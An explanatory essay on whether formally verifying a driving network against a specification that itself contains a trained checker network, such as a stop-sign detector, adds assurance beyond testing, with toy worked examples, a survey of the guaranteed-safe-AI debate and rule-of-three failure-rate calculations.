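# Whether verifying against a neural specification adds assurance beyond testing

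## Proofs, tests and specifications that contain a neural network

Neural network verification means proving mathematically that a trained network behaves as required on every input in some range, whereas a test shows only how it behaved on the inputs somebody tried. The requirement is normally a formula about numbers, but some requirements can't be written that way. For example, nobody can write down, pixel by pixel, what a stop sign looks like. Some researchers therefore train a second network to recognise stop signs, include it in the requirement, and try to prove that the driving network brakes whenever the second network outputs "yes". Whether such a proof gives more assurance than a good test is an open question, and the answer depends a good deal on exactly what the proof covers.

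### Tests and proofs

Testing a network means running it on a finite number of inputs and judging each result. Software engineers call whatever supplies the verdict the oracle, which can be a person looking at the input, a stored label or a formula. Formal verification aims to prove a claim about every input in a stated domain, including inputs nobody has collected. The claim is always relative to a specification, an exact mathematical statement of what the output has to be like. Seshia, Desai and colleagues, in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, describe the usual procedure as taking the system, a model of its environment and the specification, and returning either a proof or a counterexample, which is a concrete input on which the specification fails.

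A network with three hidden neurons shows how verification can catch an error that tests miss. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026), a set of lecture notes, gives one with two inputs and weights such as 0.33 and 1.13, and remarks that it is not very clear what the network computes. It outputs 3.049 on the input (3, 2), 9.026 on (4, 9) and 92.79 on (4, 93), so it seems to approximate the larger input. A matching specification would require the output to be within 0.25 of the larger input whenever both inputs are between 0 and 100. All three runs pass, but on (10, 0) the network outputs 10.853, which is off by 0.85. An attempt to prove the specification for the whole range would have failed, and the verification tool could have returned (10, 0) as a counterexample.

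Such proofs come from software, and its most important property is soundness, meaning that it never reports a proof of something false. A sound verification tool may still run out of time or return "unknown". The field's annual competition penalises wrong answers but not timeouts. In the 2026 round, a correct answer earned 10 points, a timeout earned none and a wrong answer lost 150 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Counterexamples are easy to check by running the input through the network, as the organisers did. A bare report of "proved" can't be checked so simply, and verification tools have bugs like other software.

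*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) gives the form that most specifications in the field take: for every input x, if P(x) holds, then Q(f(x)) holds. P is a condition on the input, Q is a condition on the network's output f(x), and a counterexample is an x that meets P while f(x) breaks Q. The oldest benchmark, ACAS Xu, fits this form. Its networks advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, using five measurements such as the distance to the other aircraft, its angle and the speeds. One property requires that the network not output "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. "Straight ahead" is a range of angles and "approaching" is a range of headings and speeds, so P consists only of intervals on five numbers.

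### Why a stop sign does not fit in a formula

"If there is a stop sign ahead, brake" has the same if-then shape. Q is easy to specify because the output must be the braking command, but P is hard. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, and no interval on any of them defines "stop sign". Shifting the sign slightly, tilting it, shading it or hiding a corner behind a branch changes thousands of the numbers but not the right answer. A formula for P would have to capture the position, shape, angle and colour of every possible stop sign. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) point out in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* that anyone who had such a formula could use it as the detector and would not need machine learning. Bollig makes the same observation about pictures of dogs.

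Seshia and colleagues consider it very hard, if not impossible, to specify a task that mimics human perception, but they note that engineers can often specify the whole machine. For an emergency braking system, the requirement might be that whenever the vehicle is moving, its distance to every obstacle exceeds some safe minimum. This can be written as a precise formula about positions, but the network receives pixels. To apply the requirement to the network, a prover needs a mathematical account of how a scene turns into an image, which is itself hard to write.

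Xie and colleagues propose to leave the difficult predicate to a network. In their example a network f takes pictures from a car's front camera and outputs "left", "right", "accelerate" or "decelerate". They suppose that somebody trains another network, g, for the single task of recognising stop signs, with outputs "yes" and "no". The requirement then becomes:

if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate".

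A neural specification is a logical property in which a trained network computes at least one of the predicates. The checker is that trained network, g, and the system is the network f whose behaviour is being assessed. Xie and colleagues suggest that developers could train their own checkers, take them from public repositories, or get them from regulators and certification bodies such as Germany's TÜV.

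### How two networks become one formula

Nothing about the neural specification is vague once g exists, because g is a fixed function with known weights. Xie and colleagues and Bollig turn networks into formulas in nearly the same way, neuron by neuron. Each neuron gets a variable for its output. Each neuron beyond the input layer also gets a constraint that ties its variable to the neurons feeding it. The usual case is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, a neuron that passes on its weighted sum if the sum is positive and outputs zero otherwise. With Y for the weighted sum (bias included) and X for the output, the constraint is:

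(if Y ≤ 0 then X = 0) and (if Y > 0 then X = Y).

The constraints for all of f's neurons, joined with "and", form a formula that is true of exactly the combinations of numbers that f would produce when run. The constraints for g's neurons form a second formula in the same way. Both networks receive the same picture, so a further constraint sets their input variables equal.

The property is added last, in negated form, because the formula is given to a solver, a program that either finds values that make a formula true or establishes that there are none. The negation of "if g outputs 'yes', f outputs 'decelerate'" is "g outputs 'yes' and f outputs something else". This can also be written as arithmetic, since a network outputs "decelerate" when that command has the highest of the four scores. The full query combines the constraints on the values inside f and g, the requirement that both networks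 receive the same input, and the negated property.

If no values satisfy the query, no violation exists anywhere in the domain and the property is proved. If some values do satisfy it, the solver returns them, and the input variables among them are a picture on which the property fails. (Theorem 1 in the paper by Xie and colleagues prints this the wrong way round, with a satisfiable negation as the mark of success. The paper's background section has the correct direction, as do the competition rules.)

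For ReLU networks, the answer can always be found in principle. Bollig shows that a formula mentioning any number of such networks can be translated, without growing unmanageably, into linear real arithmetic, a logic with a procedure that always halts with the right answer, though it may take a long time. Xie and colleagues observe that the logic is the same however many networks a query contains and whichever of them belong to the specification. The formula does not distinguish the specification network g from the network f being verified.

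An example small enough to work by hand illustrates all of this. Suppose an "image" consists of two numbers between 0 and 1, where x₁ is how red the middle of the picture is and x₂ is how clear the white lettering is. Each network has one neuron.

- Checker: G = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), with output "yes" when G ≥ 0.5.
- System: F = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 1), with output "decelerate" when F ≥ 1.

The solver searches for x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1 with G ≥ 0.5 and F < 1. Each ReLU is either off (output zero) or on (output equal to the sum), so the solver can check every combination. If the checker's neuron is off, G is 0, which contradicts G ≥ 0.5 whatever the state of the system's neuron. The checker's neuron must therefore be on, which means x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.5. If the system's neuron is off, then 2x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, and subtracting the previous inequality from this one gives x₁ ≤ −0.5, which is outside the domain.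 If the system's neuron is on, then F < 1 means 2x₁ + x₂ < 2, and the same subtraction gives x₁ < 0.5, so x₂ would have to exceed 1. No combination works, so the query is unsatisfiable, and the system brakes on every one of the infinitely many inputs for which the checker outputs "yes".

If retraining changes the system's bias from −1 to −1.2, the last combination requires only 2x₁ + x₂ < 2.2, and the solver can return x₁ = 0.55, x₂ = 1. On that input G = 0.55, so the checker outputs "yes", while F = 0.9 and the car does not brake. The failing inputs form a thin triangle covering one per cent of the domain. A tester who drew a hundred inputs uniformly at random would have about a 37 per cent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of missing the triangle.

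The toy example also shows why both networks have to be in one query. Analysed separately, G can range from 0 to 1 and F from 0 to 2, which would allow G = 1 together with F = 0. That combination is impossible only because both neurons take the same inputs, x₁ and x₂. Until recently, the standard query language could not express this directly. Its first version assumed a single network, so users merged their networks into one file before verifying. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) object in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that the merged file differs from the files people deploy, and the new version of the language lets a query name several networks.

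Checking the on-off combinations one at a time is impractical for much larger networks, because n neurons have up to 2ⁿ of them. An ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons. Practical tools compute bounds on each neuron's output over a whole region of inputs, and they split the region, or fix a neuron as on or off, only where the bounds don't settle the question. Even so, Ladner and colleagues note that the original ACAS Xu proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. If the specification includes a neural checker, the tool must handle the checker's neurons as well.

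### What the learned component looks at

A stop-sign detector is an input-only checker because its output depends only on the picture, not on what the system does next. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (2024) uses a broader input-only checker. It detects whether an image contains a given concept using CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, and checks a separate image classifier against rules about those concepts. Under one rule of the type it explores, an image with ears must not be classified as "truck". Requiring such rules to hold for all possible inputs proved too strong, so the experiments on the classifier covered selected regions of its internal representation space.

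An output-judging checker evaluates what the system has produced, like a model that grades another model's answers. The competition has included a small example for several years. A generator takes a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and produces a camera image of a vehicle at that distance. A second network, the discriminator, estimates the distance from the image. As Ladner and colleagues state it, the specification requires the estimate to fall within a slightly widened range around the requested distance. The formula differs from the stop-sign case only in that the checker's input variables equal the system's output variables.

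Some components in that position are not learned, which is easy to miss when everything is in one network file. Another benchmark in the same competition has a network that predicts how power will flow through an electricity grid, followed by a component that measures how badly the prediction breaks the grid's constraints. That component was not trained. It contains sines and cosines from the known equations, so an engineer can compare it with a textbook. Its designers wrote the sines and cosines into the network because the query language had no trigonometric functions.

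A learned component can also define the set of inputs that a proof covers. Nearly all points in the space of possible images are static that no camera would ever record, and counterexamples of that kind are not useful. The proof should instead cover realistic inputs, but Cordeiro and colleagues note that in most cases no precise mathematical definition of that set exists. The common substitute is a small region around each training example.

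Xie and colleagues suggest an autoencoder instead, a network trained to compress an input and rebuild it. An autoencoder rebuilds familiar inputs well and strange ones badly, so the specification becomes that if x and its reconstruction differ by at most ε, the original property holds of x and f(x). An image generator can also define which inputs a specification covers, by producing them. In *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (2022), a generative model defines a set of altered versions of one labelled image, and the specification is that the classifier labels every member of the set correctly. One of the competition's benchmarks uses this design on handwritten digits that a generator has slanted. In another, a trained generator supplies the missing account of how a scene becomes an image. Its output goes to a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway,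 so the proof ranges over four numbers (the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two for the surroundings) instead of pixels.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes the combination as a unification of logical specifications with deep generative models, and cites advances showing that such models can provably capture distribution shifts. Even if they can, the generator only determines which pictures the proof covers, and a poor generator makes the proof cover the wrong ones. The classifier's answer is still compared with the label that came with the original image, and no network decides whether it is correct. The autoencoder is more like the stop-sign detector, since both sit in the "if" part of the property and the solver treats them alike. But an autoencoder that rejects a realistic picture narrows the domain, while a detector that rejects a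 real stop sign misclassifies a case that the specification was supposed to cover.

### The true property and the missed failure

The true property, the one people want, is that the car brakes when there is a stop sign. The neural specification is that the car brakes when g outputs "yes", which matches the true property only as far as g is right about stop signs. An agreement proof shows that the system satisfies the neural specification on every input in a stated domain. The corresponding agreement test runs f and g on sampled inputs and counts violations, without human labels. The checker g is part of the specification in the proof and part of the oracle in the test.

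The checker can make two kinds of error. In one, it outputs "yes" for a red and white shop awning, the car correctly drives on, and the tool reports a false counterexample. Investigating this wastes time, but a person can look at the image and see that the checker was wrong.

The opposite error is a missed failure, an input on which the system violates the true property but satisfies the neural specification. Verification does not reveal it. One example occurs in the toy networks with their original weights, for which the agreement proof succeeded. A real stop sign that has faded in the sun has x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = 0.7. The checker's neuron gives G = 0.1, so its output is "no". The system's neuron gives F = 0.5, so the car does not brake. An if-then statement is true whenever its "if" part is false, so this input satisfies the specification and the proof remains valid even though the car drives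 through the junction.

With an input-only checker like g, a missed failure occurs only if the checker overlooks the sign and the system fails to brake for it on the same picture. With an output-judging checker, the system has to produce a bad output and the checker has to accept it. For example, a generated image may show a vehicle at the wrong distance while the discriminator estimates that it is at the requested distance. An agreement proof rules out every failure in the domain that the checker would have caught, so any failures that remain there are missed failures.

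## The objection that the proof only moves trust to another network

After a successful agreement proof, the car's safety depends on how often g overlooks a stop sign, and nobody has proved anything about that. One objection is that the engineers started with one network they couldn't vouch for and now have two. This objection can mean at least three different things, and answering one often leaves the others unanswered.

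### Transfer, regress and circularity

The objection is that the proof moves trust from the verified network f to the specification network g without creating any. A passenger who had to trust the driving network before the proof has to trust the stop-sign detector after it. In one experiment by Xie and colleagues, a classifier has to recognise a given traffic sign or handwritten digit, and they acknowledge in a footnote that a network "decides" the class of each image, in place of the actual label. Another of their properties requires two networks of different architecture to compute the same function up to a small error. A proof of that property would establish only that the networks agree, and the property would still hold if both mistook every stop sign for a speed limit sign.

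Trying to fix this problem by verifying g as well leads to a regress. The new specification would have to require that g output "yes" whenever the picture contains a stop sign, which again calls for a definition of "stop sign". A third network could supply one, but verifying that network would require a fourth. The regress is a problem only for someone who accepts nothing except a proof as a reason to trust a network. An engineer who is content to support g with photographs that people have labelled can stop at g, though whether such photographs are enough is open to argument.

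The proof is circular in the strict sense if the developers built in the agreement between f and g. In the extreme case, they define g to output "yes" exactly when f outputs "decelerate". The neural specification then amounts to "if f outputs 'decelerate', f outputs 'decelerate'", and the proof succeeds for every f, including one that never brakes. Real cases would be less blatant. A team short of labels might train g on f's outputs, or train both networks on the same collection of photographs, in which the annotators had skipped every snow-covered sign. In the second case, both networks would learn to ignore such signs, and the proof would still succeed because g outputs "no" on those pictures. Xie and colleagues consider it crucial to train g on a different dataset from f to avoid systematic errors, and they also prefer a different architecture and training settings.

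Circularity is a flaw in how a particular checker was developed, and a careful developer can avoid it. The objection that the proof only moves trust to another network is harder to avoid, because it applies even when a regulator has trained the detector from scratch on its own photographs.

### The transfer objection step by step

Written out as an argument, the transfer objection has four premises and a conclusion:

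1. An agreement proof shows only that f satisfies a property stated through g.
2. People want f to satisfy the true property.
3. Assurance about f therefore cannot exceed assurance about g.
4. The checker g is itself opaque, and only tests support it.
5. The proof therefore adds nothing beyond testing.

Premise 1 is true by the definition of an agreement proof. Premise 2 matters because g and the true property can differ, as researchers who build specifications from learned components acknowledge. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) constructs predicates from the similarity of embeddings, the lists of numbers a network computes to represent its input. Someone has to decide how similar two embeddings must be for a predicate to be true, and the paper acknowledges that closeness between embeddings may not perfectly match the logical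 distinction the monitor needs.

Premise 3 is wrong as it stands. If the proof's domain covers the pictures the car will meet, the reliability of g is a lower limit on the reliability of f, not an upper limit. Suppose that g overlooks one stop sign in a thousand. Then f can fail only on pictures that g overlooks, so it fails on at most one sign in a thousand. It may fail on fewer. In the toy example with two-number images, a very red sign with blurred lettering might have x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.4. The checker's neuron gives G = 0.3, so the checker outputs "no", but the system's neuron gives F = 1.2 and the car brakes anyway.

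A weaker version of the premise still holds. The proof alone cannot give more assurance about f than there is about g, and any further assurance has to come from other evidence about f. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes the same kind of allowance for the model of the world that a safety proof relies on. If the probability that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, and the proof covers n steps, the paper advises believing that the system will meet the specification with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With a one-in-a-thousand chance of error at each of a hundred steps, that is about 90 per cent. This is a lower bound because a system can behave well even where the model is wrong.

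The calculation is harder when the checker judges f's outputs, because its error rate can then depend on f. For example, a model that grades answers may not be as reliable on f's answers as it was on other systems'. A stop-sign detector doesn't have this problem, because its pictures come from the road.

Premise 4 contains two claims, that g is opaque and that only tests support it. Xie and colleagues call neural networks "inherently opaque", and they don't discuss how adding a second one affects trust in the first. The claim about tests describes current practice well. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) verifies an emergency braking system using a trained image generator in place of the camera. On a grayscale version of the problem, the procedure settled every cell of the state space, including the 38 per cent that the best previous tool had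 left unresolved. But the evidence that the generator resembles a camera consists of measurements on simulated frames, and the paper acknowledges that no formal guarantee relates the generator to the camera. The generator produces images, whereas g would judge them, but in both cases the proof's relevance to the real car depends on a network that has only been tested.

### Why the conclusion does not follow

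Premise 4 and the weaker version of premise 3 together imply that whatever the proof contributes to assurance about f rests on tests of g. The conclusion also depends on an unstated premise, that tests of g support no more than tests of f would have. This premise is true only in some cases.

The objection is correct in the simplest case, where g is a new network of about the same size as f and the only evidence for g is a test set that would have served equally well for f. Suppose a tester has a thousand labelled photographs of stop signs. She could run them through g, find that it recognises all of them, and rely on the proof to carry the result over to f. But she would learn at least as much about f by running them through f and checking whether it brakes, and she would not need a proof.

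The objection fails when the evidence about the detector g is better than any evidence about the driving network f that the same money could buy. A developer may retrain f every month, and each new version needs new tests, whereas g's test record stays valid and only the proof has to be redone. If the detector is public, twenty manufacturers might each have tested it on their own photographs. The driving network may also take inputs that the detector doesn't, such as speed and steering angle. Testing f directly would then require trying each photograph at many speeds and angles, while g can be tested on the photograph alone and the proof covers every combination. How much these advantages are worth depends on the numbers, but they are possible, so the objection's conclusion does not follow from its premises.

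Tests and proofs can also contribute to a single guarantee. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) puts confidence intervals around the perception network's behaviour and uses them to build a model of the whole system, in which each transition probability is a range. A standard tool then checks a safety property of that model. In a separate validation step, the method estimates whether the model is still valid in a new environment, and it weakens the guarantee if the model probably isn't. The proof covers all the model's behaviours, and the measurements determine how far its result can be trusted in a given environment. The measurements alone do not seem enough to establish a safety claim about the whole system, which suggests that the proof adds assurance.

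### Which step each reply denies

Defenders of neural specifications have four main replies, which don't all reject the same step of the objection. Those who point out that the checker, g, is small and narrow can accept all the premises and reject only the conclusion. If recognising stop signs is simpler than driving, a given number of tests may cover g better than they would cover the driving network, f. Those who argue that judging is easier than generating reject the same step, but for checkers that judge outputs. They expect g to be more accurate than f, perhaps even when the two are the same size, because its task is easier.

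The reply that people can inspect the checker addresses premise 4. If an analyst can establish which features of a picture make g output "yes", tests are no longer the only support for g. Separate training addresses premise 3 and directly answers the charge of circularity. If the two networks make different mistakes, missed failures are rare and f can be considerably more reliable than g. But separate training does not reduce opacity, since two networks that different teams trained on different data may be equally hard to understand.

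All four replies accept that the proof is relative to g and that g isn't the true property.

### Whether hand-written specifications are any better off

A fifth reply, the parity reply, is that the objection also applies to hand-written specifications, because nobody can prove that a hand-written specification captures what people want from the system. If that makes a proof worthless, then all formal verification is worthless, including the kind engineers already use for aircraft and microprocessors.

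The underlying question is older than neural networks. *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) set off a long dispute about what a proof of a program can show. An earlier version of the paper opens with a question the logician J. Barkley Rosser put to someone who had offered a precise definition meant to match a vague intuition: "How do you intend to show that they are the same?" Nobody can answer this with a proof, because the intuition isn't written down.

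De Millo and colleagues concluded that proofs of programs would not play the role in software engineering that proofs play in mathematics. Mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading the proof, explaining it to each other and using the result elsewhere. De Millo and colleagues claimed that program proofs don't go through these social processes. They also argued that verification is hard to justify, partly because the specifications of many real programs are complex. Their paper is still contentious. Lipton (2019), in *A Polemical Overreach?*, reports that when an editor chose it for a collection of classic papers, one of the editor's colleagues complained that it was a polemical overreach.

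Their argument partly supports the parity reply, because it suggests that human judgement is the final authority on any specification. But if confidence comes from people reading and arguing, a neural specification is harder to trust than a long formula. Colleagues can quickly read the sentence "if g outputs 'yes', brake", but it tells them very little, because the part that matters is a file of weights.

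Fetzer (1988), in *Program Verification*, argued that deductive proof suits an algorithm, which is a logical structure, but that a program is a causal model of that structure running on a machine, and no deduction can guarantee how a machine will behave. He concluded that verification could not be completely reliable even in theory. A letter in reply, *Editorial Process Verification*, accused him of misrepresenting the field, which it said had never aimed at an absolute guarantee. In the stop-sign proof, Fetzer's gap is between the formula about weighted sums and the chip in the car that computes them. The gap is the same whether the specification is a formula or a network, so it neither supports nor undermines the choice of a neural one.

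Ladkin's (2019) rebuttal of Fetzer, a message titled *Fetzer* on a system safety mailing list, bears more directly on learned checkers. It observes that verification always compares a program with some specification S, and that if S is logically equivalent to TRUE, a proof takes a single inference. Ladkin used this example to show that verification is possible, but it also shows that a proof can be worthless if S requires nothing of the program. An empty S is fairly easy to spot in a written formula, but can be hard to spot in a neural specification. If g never outputs "yes" in the domain, "if g outputs 'yes', brake" is equivalent to TRUE, and the proof succeeds for any f. Reading g's weights wouldn't reveal this, although an engineer could use the solver to check whether any input makes g output "yes".

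The parity reply is right that judgement enters every specification. Ladkin summarises a general form of this point from the computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith, who argues that verification relates a system to a model, and that there is no theory of how the model relates to the real world. But some models are much easier for people to examine than others. Given a minimum-distance requirement for emergency braking, a reader can ask whether two metres is enough at motorway speed, or whether a plastic bag counts as an obstacle. If the number or the definition is wrong, someone can change it, and everybody can see what else the change affects. The only way to dispute the network g is to find a picture it gets wrong. Retraining may then fix its answer on that picture but change its answers on others that nobody has looked at.

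*Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024) derives specifications from reference algorithms, on the hypothesis that a network is more trustworthy if its output matches that of some reference. This is agreement between two programs, much like agreement between f and g. But people can read these specifications. The condition in each one is an interval on each input, so an engineer can see which situations it covers and object to any of them.

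Nobody has a readable formula for "stop sign", though, so for that property the real alternative to g is a test set labelled by people. Anyone can look at a labelled photograph and dispute the label, which isn't possible with g's weights, but a test set covers only the pictures in it.

### Positions in the guaranteed safe AI debate

Dalrymple and colleagues give the fullest published ranking of specifications, on a scale from 0 to 7. Their proposal has three parts: a model of the world, a safety specification, and a verifier that proves the AI system meets the specification relative to the model. They allow neural predicates in the specification.

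| Level | Safety specification |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | Human judges evaluate safety from their intuitions and preferences |
| 2 | Natural language, interpreted by a black-box AI system |
| 3 | Hand-written, for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise |
| 4 | Logic at the top level, with uninterpreted neural components for certain human concepts |
| 5 | Put together by AI from parts that people have audited |
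| 6 | Hand-written, for comprehensive properties that take substantial effort to formalise |
| 7 | A complete encoding of everything people might want, in every context |

The stop-sign property belongs at level 4. It ranks above a natural-language rule because its logic is explicit and the network supplies only the meaning of one term. It also ranks above hand-written specifications of limited properties (level 3), which is surprising if the worry is trust. This is because Dalrymple and colleagues rank each approach by how much safety it would give "if successfully implemented". At level 4, success requires the neural components to have learned the right concepts, and the transfer objection questions whether they have. A ranking by how easily people could tell whether the implementation had succeeded might well put level 3 above level 4.

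Elsewhere in the paper they are more wary of learned components. Discussing reward models, networks trained to predict how much people would approve of an outcome, they call the lack of interpretability "a serious issue" and say that much work is necessary before such models can be a reliable source of specifications. Their separate scale for world models runs from 0 to 5 and puts a trained black-box simulator at level 1. They also warn that a proxy may track people's judgements in normal situations but diverge from them once a system is optimised against it. A team that retrains f on every counterexample until the proof succeeds is optimising f against g, and it may end up with a car that brakes only for the signs that g recognises.

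They answer such difficulties partly by arguing that most approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the system should do. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a later defence of the proposal, repeats this and adds that many of these specifications are explicit, so different people can audit them. It contrasts them with Constitutional AI, a method of training a model on a list of written principles, where it isn't clear how the text translates into behaviour. The contrast holds for hand-written specifications but fails at level 4, because the rule about stop signs is explicit but only g determines what it requires on a given picture.

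The defence responds to critics including Andrew Dickson, whom it quotes as arguing that proofs will concern only "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. Dickson's argument is about world models in general, but a stop-sign detector is one such representation. The defence replies that a vague model can still support a guarantee if everything it claims is true. For example, a model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees is useful even if it can't give the exact value. The equivalent for stop signs would be a cautious g that outputs "yes" for anything that might be one. The car would brake for some shop awnings, but no failures would be missed. The temperature claim can be checked with a thermometer, but nobody knows how to prove that g never overlooks a sign.

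Another critic, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, had called model weights "just completely intractable to reason about". *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* largely agrees, but says the guarantees concern the formal world model, which might contain small neural networks but none close to the size of today's large models. This gives up on large learned checkers but still allows small ones. In a comment on the response, Hatfield-Dodds dismissed the claim that sound approximations could be feasible without being vacuous, and asked for a demonstration project. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the original proposal, took the opposite view in the same discussion and blamed the 1979 paper by De Millo, Lipton and Perlis for setting computer science back by decades.

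Neider, who proposed neural specifications with Xie and Kersting in 2022, has since co-written a more cautious paper with Zheng, Ruchkin and others, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026). They describe networks inside logical specifications as one of several mechanisms for stating properties that span neural and symbolic components. They argue that large general-purpose models should serve as assistants whose work conventional tools check, and never as trusted oracles. They also warn that an error in turning a picture into a symbol can have the correct format and still invalidate all the reasoning that follows. They recommend that a perception component report its evidence, its uncertainty and the conditions in which it is reliable, and that it output "unknown" when those conditions fail, none of which a g that outputs only "yes" or "no" does.

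## How much a proof lowers the estimated failure rate

Elementary probability is enough to calculate how much a proof adds to a test. The derivations and numbers below are original unless a source is named.

### Caught failures and missed failures

The operating distribution is the mix of inputs that the system meets in use, here the camera frames from ordinary driving. The failure rate of f is the fraction of those frames that show a stop sign for which the car does not brake. If g outputs "yes" on such a frame, a solver or an agreement test can catch the failure. Otherwise it is a missed failure, so:

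failure rate of f = caught-failure rate + missed-failure rate.

An agreement proof reduces the caught-failure rate to zero on its domain, so a verified system's failure rate there equals its missed-failure rate. This holds however bad g is, but if g misses nearly all failures, the proof barely lowers the failure rate.

With an input-only checker, the missed-failure rate is at most the rate at which g overlooks signs, whatever f does. The missed-failure rate is further below that limit when the two networks make fewer mistakes on the same inputs.

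All these rates are per camera frame, which can make them look better than they are. If one frame in 200 shows a stop sign, a g that misses a fifth of all stop signs makes that error on only 0.1 per cent of frames. Rates per sign would be more informative, but an agreement test uses unlabelled frames, so nobody knows which ones contain signs.

Failures of either kind can still occur on frames outside the proof's domain, so a proof that covers 99 per cent of the frames the car will meet gives no assurance about the other 1 per cent. If the domain consists of small regions around the training images, it will contain hardly any new camera frames, and the proof will give almost no information about the failure rate on the road. The comparisons below assume that the domain covers every frame, which favours the proof.

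### The rule of three

A tester who runs f on n frames and sees no failure can put an upper limit on the failure rate but cannot show that it is zero. If the rate is p and the frames are independent, the chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This chance falls to 5 per cent when np is about 3. A rate above 3/n would therefore have produced at least one failure with at least 95 per cent probability, and statisticians call 3/n the upper 95 per cent confidence limit. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this "rule of three" to surgeons who might conclude that a complication never happens because they have not yet seen it.

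The rule assumes that the frames are independent random draws from the operating distribution. A car approaching one stop sign films it hundreds of times, and those frames are far from independent. A million frames is only about nine hours of video at 30 frames a second, so the tester should take them from many separate drives.

### Three routes to the same limit

Suppose a developer can label 3,000 random frames. The simplest test is to run f on each frame and compare its command with the label. If f never fails, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/3,000, or 0.1 per cent, on its failure rate.

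Alternatively, the developer runs g on the 3,000 frames and finds no overlooked signs, which puts an upper limit of 0.1 per cent on g's miss rate. An agreement test on a million unlabelled frames then finds no violation of the neural specification, which puts an upper limit of 0.0003 per cent on the violation rate. Every failure of f is either a violation of the neural specification or a sign that g overlooked, so the upper limit on f's failure rate is the sum, 0.1003 per cent. Each limit has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, so both hold with at least 90 per cent confidence.

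The third route replaces the agreement test with a proof, so the violation rate is exactly zero and the limit on f is 0.1 per cent.

| Evidence | Labelled frames | Unlabelled frames | Limit on f's failure rate | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct test of f | 3,000 | none | 0.1% | 95% |
| Test of g and agreement test | 3,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.1003% | at least 90% |
| Test of g and agreement proof | 3,000 | none | 0.1% | 95% |

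The proof therefore lowers the estimated failure rate by 0.0003 percentage points compared with the agreement test, and it does no better than running f on the labelled frames. There could be up to 1,003 failures per million frames after the agreement test, and up to 1,000 after the proof. In general, the proof's gain over an agreement test on m frames is 3/m. Lowering the estimate much further would take more labelled frames, which the proof doesn't supply.

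The proof lowers the limit on f's failure rate by at most 3/m compared with the agreement test, and even that slightly overstates the gain. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, a paper on the rule of three, warns that combining such limits makes the result more pessimistic than the intended 5 per cent, as adding the two limits does here. Let a be g's miss rate and b the violation rate. The chance that both tests come back clean is about e^(−3,000a − 1,000,000b). If f's failure rate were above 0.1 per cent, a and b would have to add up to more than 0.1 per cent. The chance of two clean tests would then be highest if b were zero, because g's test has the smaller sample, but it would still be under 5 per cent. Two clean tests on separate samples therefore support a limit of 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, and adding the proof does not lower that limit.

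A proof that doesn't cover every kind of frame the car meets can easily give a weaker guarantee than the agreement test, which samples all of them. If more than three frames in a million fall outside the proof's domain, the agreement test alone gives a tighter upper bound on violations than the proof alone.

### When the checker is far better than the test

A proof lowers the limit much more if g is known to be extremely reliable. Suppose g overlooks a sign on one frame in ten million. An agreement test on m = 1 million frames then gives a limit of 0.1 + 3 = 3.1 failures per million frames, where the 3 comes from the size of the test. A proof lowers the limit to 0.1 per million, a factor of 31. The proof is worth having when g's miss rate is around 3/m or smaller, because the agreement test then contributes about half the limit or more.

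Unlabelled frames are easy to collect, though, so a larger agreement test can bring the estimated failure rate much closer to the one the proof gives. Thirty million frames without a violation would bound the violation rate at 0.1 per million. A thousand cars could record that many in about 17 minutes, but they would need longer to get enough variety. The proof gives a much lower estimate only if g's miss rate is too low for a fleet of cars to measure.

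Someone also has to show that g is this accurate. By the rule of three, showing that g misses a sign in at most one frame in ten million takes 30 million randomly chosen, labelled frames without a miss. At five seconds a frame, labelling them would take one person about twenty years of working time. Labelling only frames that contain signs is much faster. If one frame in 200 has a sign, 150,000 sign frames without a miss are enough, and one person could label them in about 210 hours. The developer would have to find these frames without using g, perhaps from a map of sign locations, because a search with g would leave out the signs that g misses.

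But once those 150,000 labelled frames exist, the developer can run f on them. If f brakes every time, this test gives the same limit of one failure in ten million frames without a checker or a proof.

### Failure rates too low to test

Engineers often defend formal verification on the ground that testing cannot confirm the low failure rates some systems need. Butler and Finelli (1993) argued that testing cannot do this in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their example was a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for an average of ten billion hours before failing, so a tester would expect to wait more than a million years for a failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

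Extrapolating from the rate at which programmers find bugs doesn't make the required testing practical. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to data from an experimental program in which each successive bug was rarer than the last. According to the trend, the program would reach the required reliability after its 23rd bug, which alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

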